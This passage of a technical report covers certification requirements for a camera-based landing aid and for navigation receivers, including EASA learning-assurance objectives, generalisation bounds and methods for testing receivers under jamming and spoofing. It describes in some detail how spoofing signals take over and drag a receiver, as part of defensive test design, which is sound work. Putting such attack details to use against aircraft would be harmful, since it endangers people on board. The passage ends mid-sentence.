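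For the landing aircraft, the most sensible requirement is probably Level 3 with the added right to withdraw guidance. The camera and the satellite receiver use different technologies, as Level 4 requires, but the camera works only in daylight and within two nautical miles of the runway. A supplier might legitimately claim Level 4 for the last minutes of a daytime approach and no more than Level 2 for the rest of the flight. The contract therefore has to state which phase of flight each level applies to.

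The framework does not prescribe designs or tests. Industrial Cyber's *DHS shifts PNT conformance framework to the IEEE for improved standards development* describes it as non-prescriptive and based on outcomes, and Spirent says the department deliberately omitted test methods. This lets the same levels apply to a clock in a substation and a receiver in a ship. But one supplier could claim Level 3 after testing against a weak jammer and another after testing against a sophisticated spoofer, and the two claims would look the same to a buyer.

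A buyer needs to specify the attack in enough detail for two laboratories to repeat it: the type of signal, its power at the antenna port, its direction and duration, and whether the receiver is already tracking satellites when it begins. The levels also do not specify a probability of failure or a time within which a warning must appear, so they cannot replace integrity requirements. Meeting a level does not amount to airworthiness approval.

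The department passed the work to the standards body IEEE, whose project P1952 was still developing a standard for resilient PNT equipment in May 2026. A contract signed before the standard is published should cite a dated version of the framework and attach its own tests, because citing "IEEE 1952" would tie the contract to an unpublished text that may change.

### The European action plan

EASA announced its joint plan with EUROCONTROL on 26 March 2026. The plan separates short-term work to contain the threat from equipment changes that take longer, because no technical solution can reach every aircraft type quickly. These are the actions closest to aircraft equipment:

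| Action | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Study portable spoofing detectors and interference maps on crews' tablets | EASA | 2026 |
| Prepare for new threats, including spoofing aimed at a particular aircraft | EASA | 2026 |
| Restore satellite receivers after interference; write crew procedures to restore time and data links | EASA, with manufacturers affected | 2028 |
| Make interference and its effects available in flight simulators | EASA and EUROCONTROL | 2028 |
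| Study and support standards for adaptive antennas, signal authentication and independent clocks | EUROCAE, RTCA and ICAO | 2029 |
| Upgrade aircraft to detect, report and recover from jamming and spoofing | EASA, with manufacturers and standards bodies affected | After 2030, no date given |

EASA (2026) published some of the short-term work on 3 July in a revised safety bulletin on interference with satellite navigation, which adds standard phrases for pilots and controllers and material on cockpit tablets. ICAO's navigation panel is also developing a way for aircraft to broadcast whether interference is affecting their receivers. Controllers now have to infer interference from poor position quality, and the broadcast would report it to them directly.

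In their plan, EASA and EUROCONTROL list a report as the deliverable for the 2028 action on restoring receivers, so aircraft may not all have repaired receivers by then. The plan classifies that action as rulemaking, but it imposes no duty on manufacturers until EASA adopts a rule. The plan sets no date for spoofing detection, which matters most for integrity.

A manufacturer that fixes the landing aircraft's design in 2027 will therefore have to write its own requirements for detecting spoofing and get EASA to agree to them. It would also be wise to leave space on the fuselage for a larger antenna and choose a receiver with updatable software, because the standards for both may arrive during the aircraft's first years in service.

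## Specifying robustness for the learned component

The developer of the runway detector also has to write its robustness requirements. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 provides learning assurance objectives for this, which list what an applicant (the company seeking approval) has to specify, verify and document. Objectives prefixed LM cover the model during and after training, and those prefixed IMP cover the version that runs in the aircraft.

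Issue 2 is guidance, but EASA can make such objectives binding on a project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, required applicants to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective of the previous issue.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Example for the landing camera |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Sets stability and robustness metrics, with acceptable levels | Decides how many pixels a corner may move under image noise |
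| LM-04 | States a bound on how much worse the model may perform in operation | Estimates the highest plausible error rate on new approaches |
| LM-11 | Analyses the stability of the training process | Trains the network again from different starting weights |
| LM-12 | Verifies the trained model's stability across the whole ODD | Adds noise to images from every distance and runway type |
| LM-13 | Verifies the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Tests rain, unfamiliar scenes and deliberately difficult images |
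| LM-14 | Checks the LM-04 bound with the test data | Compares the predicted and measured error rates |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Repeats the stability and robustness checks on the implemented model | Runs the images through the aircraft's own computer |

### Choosing metrics and acceptable levels

Under LM-02, the applicant chooses the metrics for stability and robustness, sets an acceptable level for each, and records them in the planning documents. EASA leaves the levels to the applicant because they generally depend on the use case, but it expects the disturbance in a stability test to be representative of the ODD. For the landing camera, the developer would measure how noisy the images become in the lowest light in which the system operates, and test with at least that much noise.

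The developer should fix the levels before training. Anyone who sets them after seeing the results can choose levels that the model already meets.

Choosing the robustness metric needs as much thought as setting the required level. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) points out that with a typical camera and approach, an error of more than two pixels in a runway corner can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path. Two pixels are only 0.1% of the width of a 2,000-pixel image, so a metric that expresses corner error as a share of the image would make a dangerous detector look excellent. A better metric converts the corner error into a position error at the distance from the runway where it occurs.

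EASA also wants the applicant to confirm that the system cannot learn in operation.

### What a generalisation bound says

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform well on data it has not seen. For LM-04, the applicant has to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the generalisation gap of a model f as

$$G(f, D_{\text{train}}) = \lVert E_{\text{out}}(f,m) - E_{\text{in}}(f, D_{\text{train}}, m) \rVert$$

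Here D_train is the training data, m is the error metric, E_in is the error on the training data, and E_out is the expected error in operation. Nobody can measure E_out before the system enters service, so the applicant looks for a limit that the gap is unlikely to exceed:

$$P\big(G(f, D_{\text{train}}) < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable gap, and δ is the accepted probability that the gap exceeds ε because the training data happened to be unrepresentative.

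Issue 2 prints a bound that uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. With d as the VC dimension and N as the number of training examples, the bound is

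$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

More data tightens the bound and a more flexible model loosens it. Suppose the runway detector has one million independent training images and the developer accepts a δ of 0.001. For a VC dimension of 10,000,

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times \ln 200 + \ln 1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.23$$

For a VC dimension of one million, the bound on the gap is about 0.83. If the detector marks the wrong place in 1% of its training images, these bounds allow it to do so in up to 24% of images in service for the smaller VC dimension and 84% for the larger. The safety budget for the example aircraft allows a dangerous error on no more than 1 approach in 1,000. Reducing the gap alone to 0.001 would take about 170 billion images for the smaller VC dimension and 17 trillion for the larger.

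The printed formula also becomes unreliable when the VC dimension approaches the number of examples. For a VC dimension of two million it gives less than 0.003, which would mean that a far more flexible model generalises almost perfectly. A common textbook version adds 1 to the first logarithm and gives 1.3 for a VC dimension of one million. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.3 provides no information. This matters for the landing camera because the VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with the number of weights, and a runway detector may have several million.

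VC bounds are loose because they have to hold for every model in the family and every distribution of inputs. A large network is flexible enough to memorise a million images with random labels, and the bound has to cover that case. Real runways have regular shapes and markings, and training on images of them usually produces a network that does much better than the worst case. EASA accepts that bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

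### What EASA suggests instead

One option EASA mentions is to compress the model, since a simpler model has a tighter bound. The more practical option is to derive the bound from a separate test set, because the bound then does not depend on the model's complexity. The simplest version, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a finished model and n independent test examples:

$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

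With one million independent test images and the same δ of 0.001, the margin is about 0.0019, more than 400 times smaller than 0.83. The drawback, according to EASA, is that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training data.

For the landing camera, the developer has to count independent approaches instead of images. With 3,000 approaches, the margin grows to 0.034. If none of them produces a dangerous error, the zero-failure calculation used for the safety budget gives a much lower limit of 0.0023 at the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for common errors, such as slightly misplaced corners.

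The bound also assumes that the developer did not use the test set to improve the model. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a poor result may invalidate the test set, requiring the applicant to create a new one. Even without retraining, choosing the best of 100 finished networks by their scores on 10,000 test examples raises the margin from about 0.019 to 0.024. Repeated retraining in response to the test results is worse, because no simple correction accounts for it.

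Under LM-14, the applicant uses the test set to check the bound stated under LM-04. This check is useful if the bound came from theory or the training data, but it adds almost nothing if the bound came from the same test set. In that case, a careful developer would hold back some approaches for the check.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) gives an example of such a statistical requirement from a real project. A neural network developed at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA estimates a helicopter's weight during takeoff from 14 flight parameters. Its average error on the test set must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. Its average error over the whole ODD must also, with at least 99% probability, be within 5% of the test-set error, so at most 3.15% of the maximum takeoff weight.

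A limit on average error is much easier to demonstrate than a rare failure rate. If the standard deviation of the errors roughly equals their average, about 2,650 independent test samples are enough. But the helicopter could meet the 3% average and still be 30% wrong on one takeoff in a thousand. A requirement on average error therefore suits tracking wear on components, one of the planned uses, but the landing camera also needs a limit on rare large errors.

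For small problems, a developer can avoid statistics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes dividing the input space into a grid and comparing the network's output with the correct answer at every grid point. The generalisation gap for those points is then exactly zero. The method suits a network that replaces a decision table that has only a few numerical inputs. It cannot work for a camera, because even for greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits.

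Valentin and colleagues warn that good results on test data alone may not show whether a network has learned what a runway looks like or relies on accidental patterns, such as the colour of the haze in the training images. They split a runway detector's internal signals into 512 components and sorted these by whether each behaved consistently across images from two simulators and two satellite sources. The detector's output depended almost entirely on the consistent components. This is encouraging evidence that the detector generalises, but a component that is consistent across these four sources might still behave differently in footage from a real aircraft.

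### Stable training and a stable model

LM-11 concerns the training process. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs can produce different networks. EASA expects the applicant to consider the effects of replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random starting weights and training settings.

For the runway detector, the developer might train ten networks from different starting weights and compare how often they miss runways. If nine miss 1 runway in 1,000 and the tenth misses 1 in 50, the training process is unstable, even if the developer plans to install one of the nine. The next update will require new training, and evidence from the old network will then be of little use in assessing the new one. Repeating the training from the same starting weights is not an adequate test because it shows only that the computer can reproduce a calculation.

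LM-12 requires the applicant to verify that the finished network is stable under the disturbances it will meet in operation, such as sensor noise. The verification has to cover the whole ODD, including edge and corner cases. An edge case has a rare value of one ODD parameter, such as a glide angle of 8°. A corner case combines several rare values, such as an 8° glide angle, an 18-metre runway and a sun 5° above the horizon. EASA also lists singular points, where a small change in the input can cause an abrupt change in the output. For the detector, this might happen when the near corners of the runway are just leaving the image.

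An average over all images can hide such places, so the developer should report stability separately for each part of the ODD.

### Adverse conditions, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial cases

Under LM-13, the applicant verifies that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. EASA gives snow and fog as examples for computer vision, but whether they belong in this test depends on the applicant's declared ODD. The landing camera's ODD allows light rain and excludes fog. The detector therefore has to find the runway in light rain, whereas a test in fog checks whether the system detects that it is outside its ODD.

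EASA then adds out-of-distribution test cases (scenes unlike the training data) and adversarial ones. Requirements-based tests cover only conditions that somebody thought to write down, and a neural network can fail on inputs that nobody considered. When the scene is a motorway, or a runway covered in construction equipment, the system should usually withhold its guidance, so an accuracy score is the wrong measure.

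EASA uses "adversarial" broadly, for cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour. These include images that a search program has altered to find weak points in the network that random testing rarely finds. Such weak points matter even without an attacker, because an unusual pattern of shadows may trigger the same weakness as the program's pattern of pixels.

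EASA suggests adding the adversarial images to the data and retraining the network. Retraining improves the network's behaviour on the failures already found, but it creates a new network, so the developer has to produce at least part of the evidence for stability and generalisation again. EASA also considers formal methods (mathematical proof) promising for LM-13, but notes that current methods appear to be limited to local evaluations.

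### Repeating the checks on the installed model

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller ones. They may round the weights to fewer digits or use different mathematical libraries. EASA therefore asks them to repeat the stability check (IMP-09) and the robustness check (IMP-10) on the inference model, the version that produces outputs in operation.

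Rounding can matter most where the network is already close to a mistake. A detector that scores the runway only slightly above the taxiway before rounding may score the taxiway higher afterwards, even though its average accuracy has hardly changed. The developer should compare the two versions image by image as well as on overall performance.

Valot and colleagues chose the strictest solution, requiring the installed model's outputs to match the trained model's bit for bit. This makes it much easier to carry evidence over from one version to the other, and it is a reasonable demand for a small network on a conventional avionics processor. A camera network may need a graphics processor, and EASA says such hardware will require specific guidance, partly because its internal timing can be unpredictable. For the landing camera, it is probably more realistic to specify a small permitted difference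 in outputs and repeat the tests on the aircraft's own computer.

The list of test cases under IMP-10 includes edge, corner and out-of-distribution cases but omits the adversarial ones found in LM-13, and EASA doesn't explain why. A developer should run the stored adversarial images on the installed model anyway, because this takes little effort and conversion may have introduced new weaknesses.

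### Three sample requirements

The following requirement for the landing camera is badly written:

> The runway detector shall be robust to sensor noise and bad weather.

A requirement that the detector be "robust to noise and weather" does not specify how much noise or which weather, and it sets no limit on the detector's error. The developer could therefore claim that almost any result passes, and an authority could reject it. The requirement also combines stability under noise with robustness in weather, which need different tests.

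A better stability requirement, with illustrative numbers, would be:

> In each distance band of the ODD, image noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 grey levels out of 256 shall move each detected runway corner by no more than 0.1 pixels in at least 99% of images. The developer shall show this with 95% confidence on the installed model.

The noise figure would come from measurements of the camera in low light, and the limit of 0.1 pixels comes from the geometry. If two corners of an 18-metre runway each move by 0.1 pixels in opposite directions, the runway's width in the image changes by 0.2 pixels. At 2 nautical miles, with the example's focal length, this changes the estimated distance by about 76 metres and the height by 4 metres. If the height error has to stay below 10 metres, this leaves 6 metres for all other sources of error.

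If every image passes, the developer needs about 300 independent images in each distance band. The requirement still allows large jumps in 1% of images. Isolated jumps are acceptable here because the filter's gate can reject them, but a run of similar errors in successive images could mislead it. A robustness requirement can cover that case:

> On approaches within the ODD in light rain, with drops on the lens, the runway detector shall not cause a height error above 10 metres for longer than one second on more than 1 approach in 1,000. It shall find the runway in time for guidance on at least 99% of these approaches. The developer shall show both with 95% confidence, without relying on the runtime monitor.

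The limit of 1 in 1,000 matches the network's share of the safety budget in the example. Because the requirement applies to rain alone, good results in dry weather cannot compensate for bad ones on a wet lens. Testing without the monitor prevents the developer from counting the monitor's contribution twice. To show that the network meets the limit, the developer needs 3,000 independent approaches in rain with no dangerous errors.

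Without the second sentence, a detector that never found a runway would meet the requirement, because it would never give a wrong height. If 5% of all approaches take place in light rain, failing to find the runway in 1% of those approaches uses half the example's overall limit of 1 lost approach in 1,000. A complete specification would also tighten the 10-metre limit as the aircraft descends.

Valot and colleagues' requirements are equally easy to verify, but they cover much less than their headings suggest. The stability requirement limits the effect of changing the inputs by the smallest step the computer can represent, so it concerns rounding errors. The robustness requirement keeps the network's internal calculations within their specified ranges. Both are useful for software, but neither would show how the weight estimate responds to a noisy sensor, which is what EASA means by stability.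 An applicant who used the same wording would need further requirements to satisfy LM-12 and LM-13.

### Why the guidance sets no thresholds

Two manufacturers could propose very different levels for the same kind of runway detector, and the wording of LM-02 would not show which was right. An applicant also has an incentive to propose a level that its network already reaches. A small company may not learn what EASA will accept until it has paid for the training data.

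EASA leaves the levels open mainly because they depend on the use case. A one-pixel error may be harmless for a system that warns of vehicles on the runway but unacceptable for one that computes a landing path. EASA also describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance.

LM-09 limits the applicant's choice by requiring it to feed the performance measured on the test set back into the safety assessment. A manufacturer that allowed its detector to be dangerously wrong on 1 approach in 50 would have to compensate for those errors elsewhere in the system. This requirement works well for failure rates but less well for stability, because converting a limit in pixels into a probability of harm requires assumptions about the filter and the aircraft.

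*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) similarly argues that Europe's general AI standards cannot fix thresholds for particular fields. A common threshold does work in satellite navigation, where standards bodies could write one interference mask because aircraft receivers use the same satellite signals and perform much the same task. General guidance for every learned component in aviation should not set a single threshold, but a standard for runway detectors alone could reasonably do so.

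The FAA may arrive at robustness levels through individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its agreement with Collins Aerospace on the company's altitude-suggesting network applies to several of the agency's equipment standards. If the FAA and EASA published the levels they accepted in such projects, later applicants would have a starting point.

### How ISO/IEC 24029 compares

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from the international committee on AI standards, SC 42, whose work EASA follows, covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys methods of assessing robustness and groups them as statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods.

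The series is narrower than EASA's objectives because it covers only the assessment of a network. It has no equivalent of the aircraft safety assessment from which a developer can derive acceptable levels and, like EASA, leaves the user to set them. It applies to any industry, so a developer has to supply the aviation context.

Part 2 is most useful for LM-12. It treats stability as a property that must hold across a stated region of inputs, and sensitivity as how much the output varies there. For one runway image, the region might contain every version in which no pixel changes by more than two grey levels. A proof that no corner in the output moves by more than 0.1 pixels would cover all those versions, including ones that no test would have produced. It would cover only that image, so the developer would still need evidence for other runways and other lighting conditions.

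It is less helpful for LM-13, because a simple range of pixel values does not describe well how a raindrop bends and hides parts of the scene. ISO's definition of robustness, the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, could also cause confusion, because no developer could demonstrate this for a landing camera. A contract that cites ISO/IEC 24029 should therefore also state the ODD, the disturbances and the levels.

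### How the newer documents change the objectives

The objectives are moving from EASA's concept papers into draft rules and an industry standard. In NPA 2025-07, EASA gives the specifications their own acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, under the name DS.AI. According to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, the proposal covers both supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones.

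In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says assurance requirements will depend on a system's level of authority and safety impact. A developer planning both display and autopilot versions of the runway detector should collect evidence for the stricter case from the start, because adding independent test data later is expensive.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes EASA's aim as bounded and managed uncertainty, because nobody can verify every behaviour of an AI system. Two of the changes it describes could affect robustness evidence. Applicants could run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data before relying on it. They could also ask for an assurance level one step lower if the system clearly makes flying safer overall, although never for the most catastrophic failures.

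Shadow operation would suit the landing camera well. An aircraft could record the detector's output on every approach without showing it to the pilot, and the developer could later compare it with an accurate position. This would provide data from real approaches that nobody had selected for testing. A lower assurance level would be less valuable, because it would reduce development work without making the network more accurate.

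ED-324 covers a smaller range of systems. SAE International and EUROCAE limited Draft 7 to models that learn from labelled data before installation and do not adapt in service, and to functions up to assurance level C. If misleading guidance from the landing camera requires level B, the developer cannot use the standard for that function. Valot and colleagues add that unsupervised learning is outside the standard's scope. This exclusion affects their design, which uses an unsupervised model to detect OOD inputs, and could affect a similar monitor for the landing camera.

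The draft also treats generalisation differently. EASA's LM-04 calls for a limit on the gap between the measured error and the error in operation. According to Valot and colleagues, ED-324 requires the learned component to meet its performance requirements on any data not seen in training or testing. Both approaches lead to similar evidence, because a developer can support either claim only with a statistical argument from a test set. ED-324's wording has the advantage of tying the result to a requirement, since a small gap doesn't help if the measured error is already too large.

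Draft 7 leaves information security out of scope, so a developer who follows it needs another method for deliberate attacks. Adversarial test cases that expose ordinary weaknesses still belong in the safety evidence that EASA expects under LM-13. SAE's first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, so the draft's objectives may well change before publication. Because EASA's rulemaking also builds on Issue 2, a manufacturer starting now can plan around the LM and IMP objectives. The manufacturer should record which test supports which objective, so it can match the evidence to new wording without repeating the tests.

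## Testing reception under jamming and spoofing

Almost every country prohibits transmitting on satellite navigation frequencies without special permission, so the developer of the landing aircraft needs permission to use a jammer beside the runway. Most projects begin with simulated signals sent to the receiver by cable, continue with radiated signals in a shielded chamber and recordings of real interference, and end with a licensed field trial. Cable tests are cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, while field trials allow only a few runs but include the whole aircraft.

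### What to measure

Jamming first lowers C/N₀, the ratio of a satellite's signal power to the noise power in one hertz of bandwidth. A receiver at the minimum specified GPS signal power has a C/N₀ of about 43 dB-Hz without interference. With interference, the effective value is

$$\frac{1}{(C/N_0)_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{1}{C/N_0} + \frac{J/C}{Q\,R_c}$$

where all ratios are plain numbers instead of decibels. J/C is the ratio of interference power to signal power, and R_c is the code rate, 1.023 million chips per second for the civil GPS code. Q, the jamming resistance, depends on how much the interference overlaps the signal's spectrum. It is about 1 for a narrowband jammer in the middle of the band and higher for less harmful interference.

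The formula predicts a loss of only 0.5 dB at the narrowband limit of the interference mask, −150.5 dBW. At −126 dBW, the upper test level proposed for the landing aircraft, C/N₀ falls to about 27 dB-Hz, where many receivers begin to lose satellites. *Receiver-Aware Analysis and Verification of the Spectral Separation Coefficient Under Interference-Induced Degradation* (2026) reports that Q reliably predicts the loss for different types of interference, in real and simulated data. A receiver that loses much more than the formula predicts may have a fault elsewhere, such as an overloaded amplifier.

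Spoofing can leave C/N₀ unchanged or raise it, so spoofing tests need measures based on time and position. Suppose false signals reach the antenna at time zero and shift the computed height by 1 metre per second. The error passes a 10-metre limit after 10 seconds, and the system gives a warning after 14. The time to detect is 14 seconds, and the largest position error before a warning is 14 metres. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2020) also defines a time-to-alert, which starts only when the unsafe condition occurs and is 4 seconds in this example. A supplier could quote either time, so the requirement must specify when timing starts.

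The false alarm rate is the number of warnings per hour or per approach when no interference is present. The time to recover runs from the end of the interference until position, date and time are all correct again.

CEN's general approach is to compare each measure with its value in an undisturbed run. Missing data can distort the comparison. Suppose a receiver outputs 1,000 positions in an undisturbed run, 50 of them wrong by more than 5 metres. Under jamming it outputs only 400, with 12 such errors. The share of large errors has fallen from 5% to 3%, although the receiver output no position for most of the run. If the laboratory counts missing positions as failures, the failure rate under jamming is 61%.

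### Simulated signals by cable

In a cable test, a simulator generates the signals that an aircraft on a chosen flight path would receive from every satellite in view. A second generator adds the interference, and a cable carries the combined signal to the receiver's antenna port. The testers know the true position and the interference power exactly, so they can measure all the quantities above and find the power at which the receiver fails.

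In aviation receiver tests such as those in DO-229, RTCA's standard for GPS receivers that use satellite-based corrections, a laboratory applies interference at the levels set by the mask and checks the receiver's accuracy and its ability to find satellites. A developer can use the same equipment to test the receiver against stronger jamming and against spoofing.

How a spoofing attack begins matters as much as its power. CEN describes a false signal that first overlaps the genuine one at slightly higher power, takes over the receiver's tracking, and then moves away until the two are more than one chip apart, about 293 metres for the civil GPS code. If the attacker shifts the range by 1 metre per second, the overlap lasts almost five minutes. The landing aircraft's camera guidance lasts about 87 seconds, so an entire approach could take place during the overlap. A test that starts with a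 false position several kilometres away would miss this case.

The receiver may follow the false signal, stay with the genuine one or lose both. The laboratory should record these outcomes separately, because losing both signals leads to a warning and following the false one may not. The cable test is harsher than most real attacks in one respect, because the simulator already has the aircraft's position and motion, which a real attacker has to estimate to align the signals.

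The cable bypasses the antenna and the fuselage, so the test does not capture the direction of the interference. Testing an adaptive antenna this way requires a separate cable for each element, with the correct timing differences between the signals.

### Radiated signals in a shielded chamber

A shielded chamber keeps the test signals inside, and absorbent material on its walls reduces reflections. Transmitting antennas around the chamber send satellite signals and interference to the real antenna, which the developer can mount on a section of fuselage. This test shows how well an adaptive antenna suppresses jamming from each direction, and how much interference enters through cables and gaps in the equipment's casing.

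The arrangement of the transmitters can distort the results of a chamber test. If one antenna transmits all the signals that simulate genuine satellites, they arrive from a single direction, as a spoofer's would, and a receiver that checks direction might reject them. No chamber reproduces the changing ground reflections during an approach, and few can hold a whole aircraft, so the developer still has to measure how much shielding the complete fuselage provides.

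### Replaying recorded interference

A recorder can store the raw radio signal from a flight or a drive, and a laboratory can later play it into any receiver. CEN favours this method for road equipment because it is more realistic than full simulation, easy to repeat, quick and affordable. Recording 20 million four-byte samples per second produces 288 gigabytes an hour.

A recording retains the limits of the equipment that made it, so if a strong jammer overloaded the recorder, every replay contains the distortion. The signals also carry their original date, so a receiver that checks Galileo's message authentication will reject them unless the laboratory sets the receiver's clock back. For the landing aircraft, the laboratory must replay the inertial data in step with the satellite signals. Otherwise the inertial unit on the bench registers no motion while the satellite-derived position moves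 at 70 knots.

The European EN 16803 series standardizes this method for road positioning equipment. Part 1 defines the terms and basic measures. CEN's *EN 16803-2:2020* (2020) covers replay tests without an attack, which measure accuracy, integrity, continuity, availability and time to first position. CEN's *EN 16803-3:2020* (2020) adds tests under jamming, spoofing and meaconing, and a laboratory can apply it only together with Part 2.

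In the series, a laboratory specialising in satellite navigation prepares the scenarios, and a general radio laboratory replays them and reports how far performance falls. For jamming, the preferred method in Part 3 is to keep the interference in a separate file and add it during replay, so that the laboratory can combine one jammer with every recorded road environment. Part 3 also proposes generating the jamming in software, which can produce more types of signal than the jammers on sale. Spoofing signals must be closely synchronised with the satellite signals, so the spoofing scenarios simulate both.

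A test also has to be long enough. CEN's technical report quotes a bound on the number of independent samples N needed to keep a measured error distribution within ε of the true one, except with probability δ:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 positions, or five hours of testing at one position per second. Successive positions share many of the same errors, so the test has to last longer.

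The series is weakest on the choice of attacks. Part 3 states that Part 4 will define standardised attack scenarios in detail. CEN's *EN 16803-4:2024* (2024) explains how to plan, record and validate scenarios, but has no clause devoted to attacks. An annex to Part 3 proposes attack scenarios, but it is informative, so laboratories do not have to use them. Part 4 aims for two urban scenarios from different laboratories to lead to the same verdict on a receiver, which is hard to achieve for security tests without agreed attacks.

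Part 4 of EN 16803 encourages accredited testing but leaves certification to another standard. For the landing aircraft, the developer could use the EN 16803 method but would need recordings from flights instead of roads.

### Field trials and Jammertest 2026

A field trial exposes the complete aircraft to real transmissions and to effects that nobody thought to simulate. The developer records the same measures as in the laboratory, but the power at the antenna changes as the aircraft moves and turns. Measuring position errors also requires a reference at least ten times as accurate as the equipment under test, according to CEN's definition. Precise satellite positioning, the usual reference, may fail under the same jamming, so the trial needs optical tracking or a very good inertial unit.

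The largest open trial is Jammertest, on the Norwegian island of Andøya. u-blox's *Jammertest 2026 Norway* dates the latest one to 14 to 18 September 2026. Kongsberg's *Jammertest 2026* lists the hosts as the Norwegian public roads, communications, defence research, metrology and space agencies, with the company Testnor. According to the organisers' paper, *Jammertest* (2026), the roads administration leads the event and the communications authority manages the transmissions. Mountains shield the mainland from the signals, and the nearest neighbour to the west is about 1,000 km away.

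The paper describes the equipment used up to 2025. A high-power jammer sends tones, noise and frequency sweeps on up to eight channels at once. Small jammers of the kind sold for cars operate alone, in circles and on drones. For meaconing, antennas behind a mountain ridge receive genuine signals, and optical fibre carries them to a transmitter on the other side. The spoofing includes coherent attacks, which continue the genuine signals with a very small shift, and incoherent attacks, in which a different set of satellites suddenly appears. The organisers also jam aeroplanes, helicopters and drones flying instrument approaches at the local airport, which is the part of the event most relevant to the landing aircraft.

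In 2026 the transmitters launched hundreds of attacks, according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*. Simple receivers showed positions in lakes or out at sea, and the time on smart watches jumped. ESA reports the first authenticated Galileo position and preliminary evidence that receivers picked up signals from its two Celeste demonstration satellites in low Earth orbit, including under interference. ESA also tested improved versions of two monitoring stations for EGNOS, Europe's satellite correction system, and collected dozens of terabytes of data that it still has to analyse. Testnor recorded signals for a playback service that could let laboratories replay real attacks.

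These results are little guide to how often aircraft equipment failed, because the organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish it. In one aviation result from the 2024 event, a rescue helicopter and a small aeroplane recorded routes they had not flown, according to *O que acontece quando hackers conseguem enganar o GPS?*, a Portuguese-language summary of a BBC report.

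The organisers of Jammertest want survival there to become a selling point and see the event as an alternative to strict regulation. A buyer should be cautious when a supplier claims that its receiver survived, because the head of the event says in ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* that the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point. The supplier therefore has to say which tests its receiver passed and at what power. The organisers publish the test catalogue and a log of the actual transmissions, so a buyer can check the supplier's measurements against them.

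### A test table for the landing aircraft

The criteria below are illustrative and follow from the example's earlier requirements.

| Test | Input | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 3,000 approaches without interference | Replay | No interference warning |
| Weak jamming | Tone at −150.5 dBW | Cable | Position error stays within its limits |
| Strong jamming | Tone raised in steps to −126 dBW | Cable, then chamber | Warning within 2 seconds of losing position; no false position, date or time |
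| Recovery | Jamming or spoofing that stops after 10 minutes | Cable | Position, date and time correct within 60 seconds, without a reset |
| Slow spoofing | False signals at −155 dBW that shift height by 1 metre per second | Cable | System stops using the satellite position before the height error exceeds 10 metres |
| Jamming, then spoofing | One watt of jamming, a pause, then a false position | Cable, then field | System never presents the false position as valid |
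| Meaconing | Genuine signals delayed by 33 microseconds | Cable, then field | System detects the clock jump and excludes the signals |
| Complete approach | Jamming near an airfield | Field | Camera guidance continues, or the pilot gets a warning in time to go around |

The slow spoofing test is probably the hardest to pass, because the system has only 10 seconds to react and the receiver alone may not detect the error in that time. If the system detects the error using the position estimated from the camera images, the developer must run this test on the complete navigation system.

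The sequence of jamming, a pause and then spoofing is based on an ESA field test. CEN notes that spoofing straight after jamming is easy to detect, because the false signals appear just after the receiver has lost the genuine ones. A pause of several minutes lets the receiver recover first, so the laboratory can see whether it detects the spoofing without that clue.

The laboratory should repeat each spoofing test with different satellite positions and starting times, because a single pass is weak evidence. About 300 runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for that attack. The false alarm test needs more than 72 hours of recordings, since each approach has 87 seconds of guidance. Ten successful field approaches would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 26%, so the field trial is mainly for finding problems that the laboratory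 tests missed.

Purchase contracts may eventually be able to cite shared test procedures. *Standard for Resilient Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) User Equipment* announces an IEEE committee that will write test plans for the organisation's P1952 resilience standard and recognise independent laboratories.

### How a learned detector classifies interference

A receiver that knows the type of interference can choose a suitable countermeasure, such as a notch filter for a steady tone. Hand-written rules can recognise a few clear cases, but jammers vary so much that many researchers train classifiers instead. *JSR-GFNet* (2026) proposes a neural network to identify the interference type.

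Soner, Aksoy and Halaçlı (2026), in *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms*, describe a design small enough for an anti-jam antenna made by their company, EDGE Microwave. It works on the raw signal, before the receiver searches for satellites:

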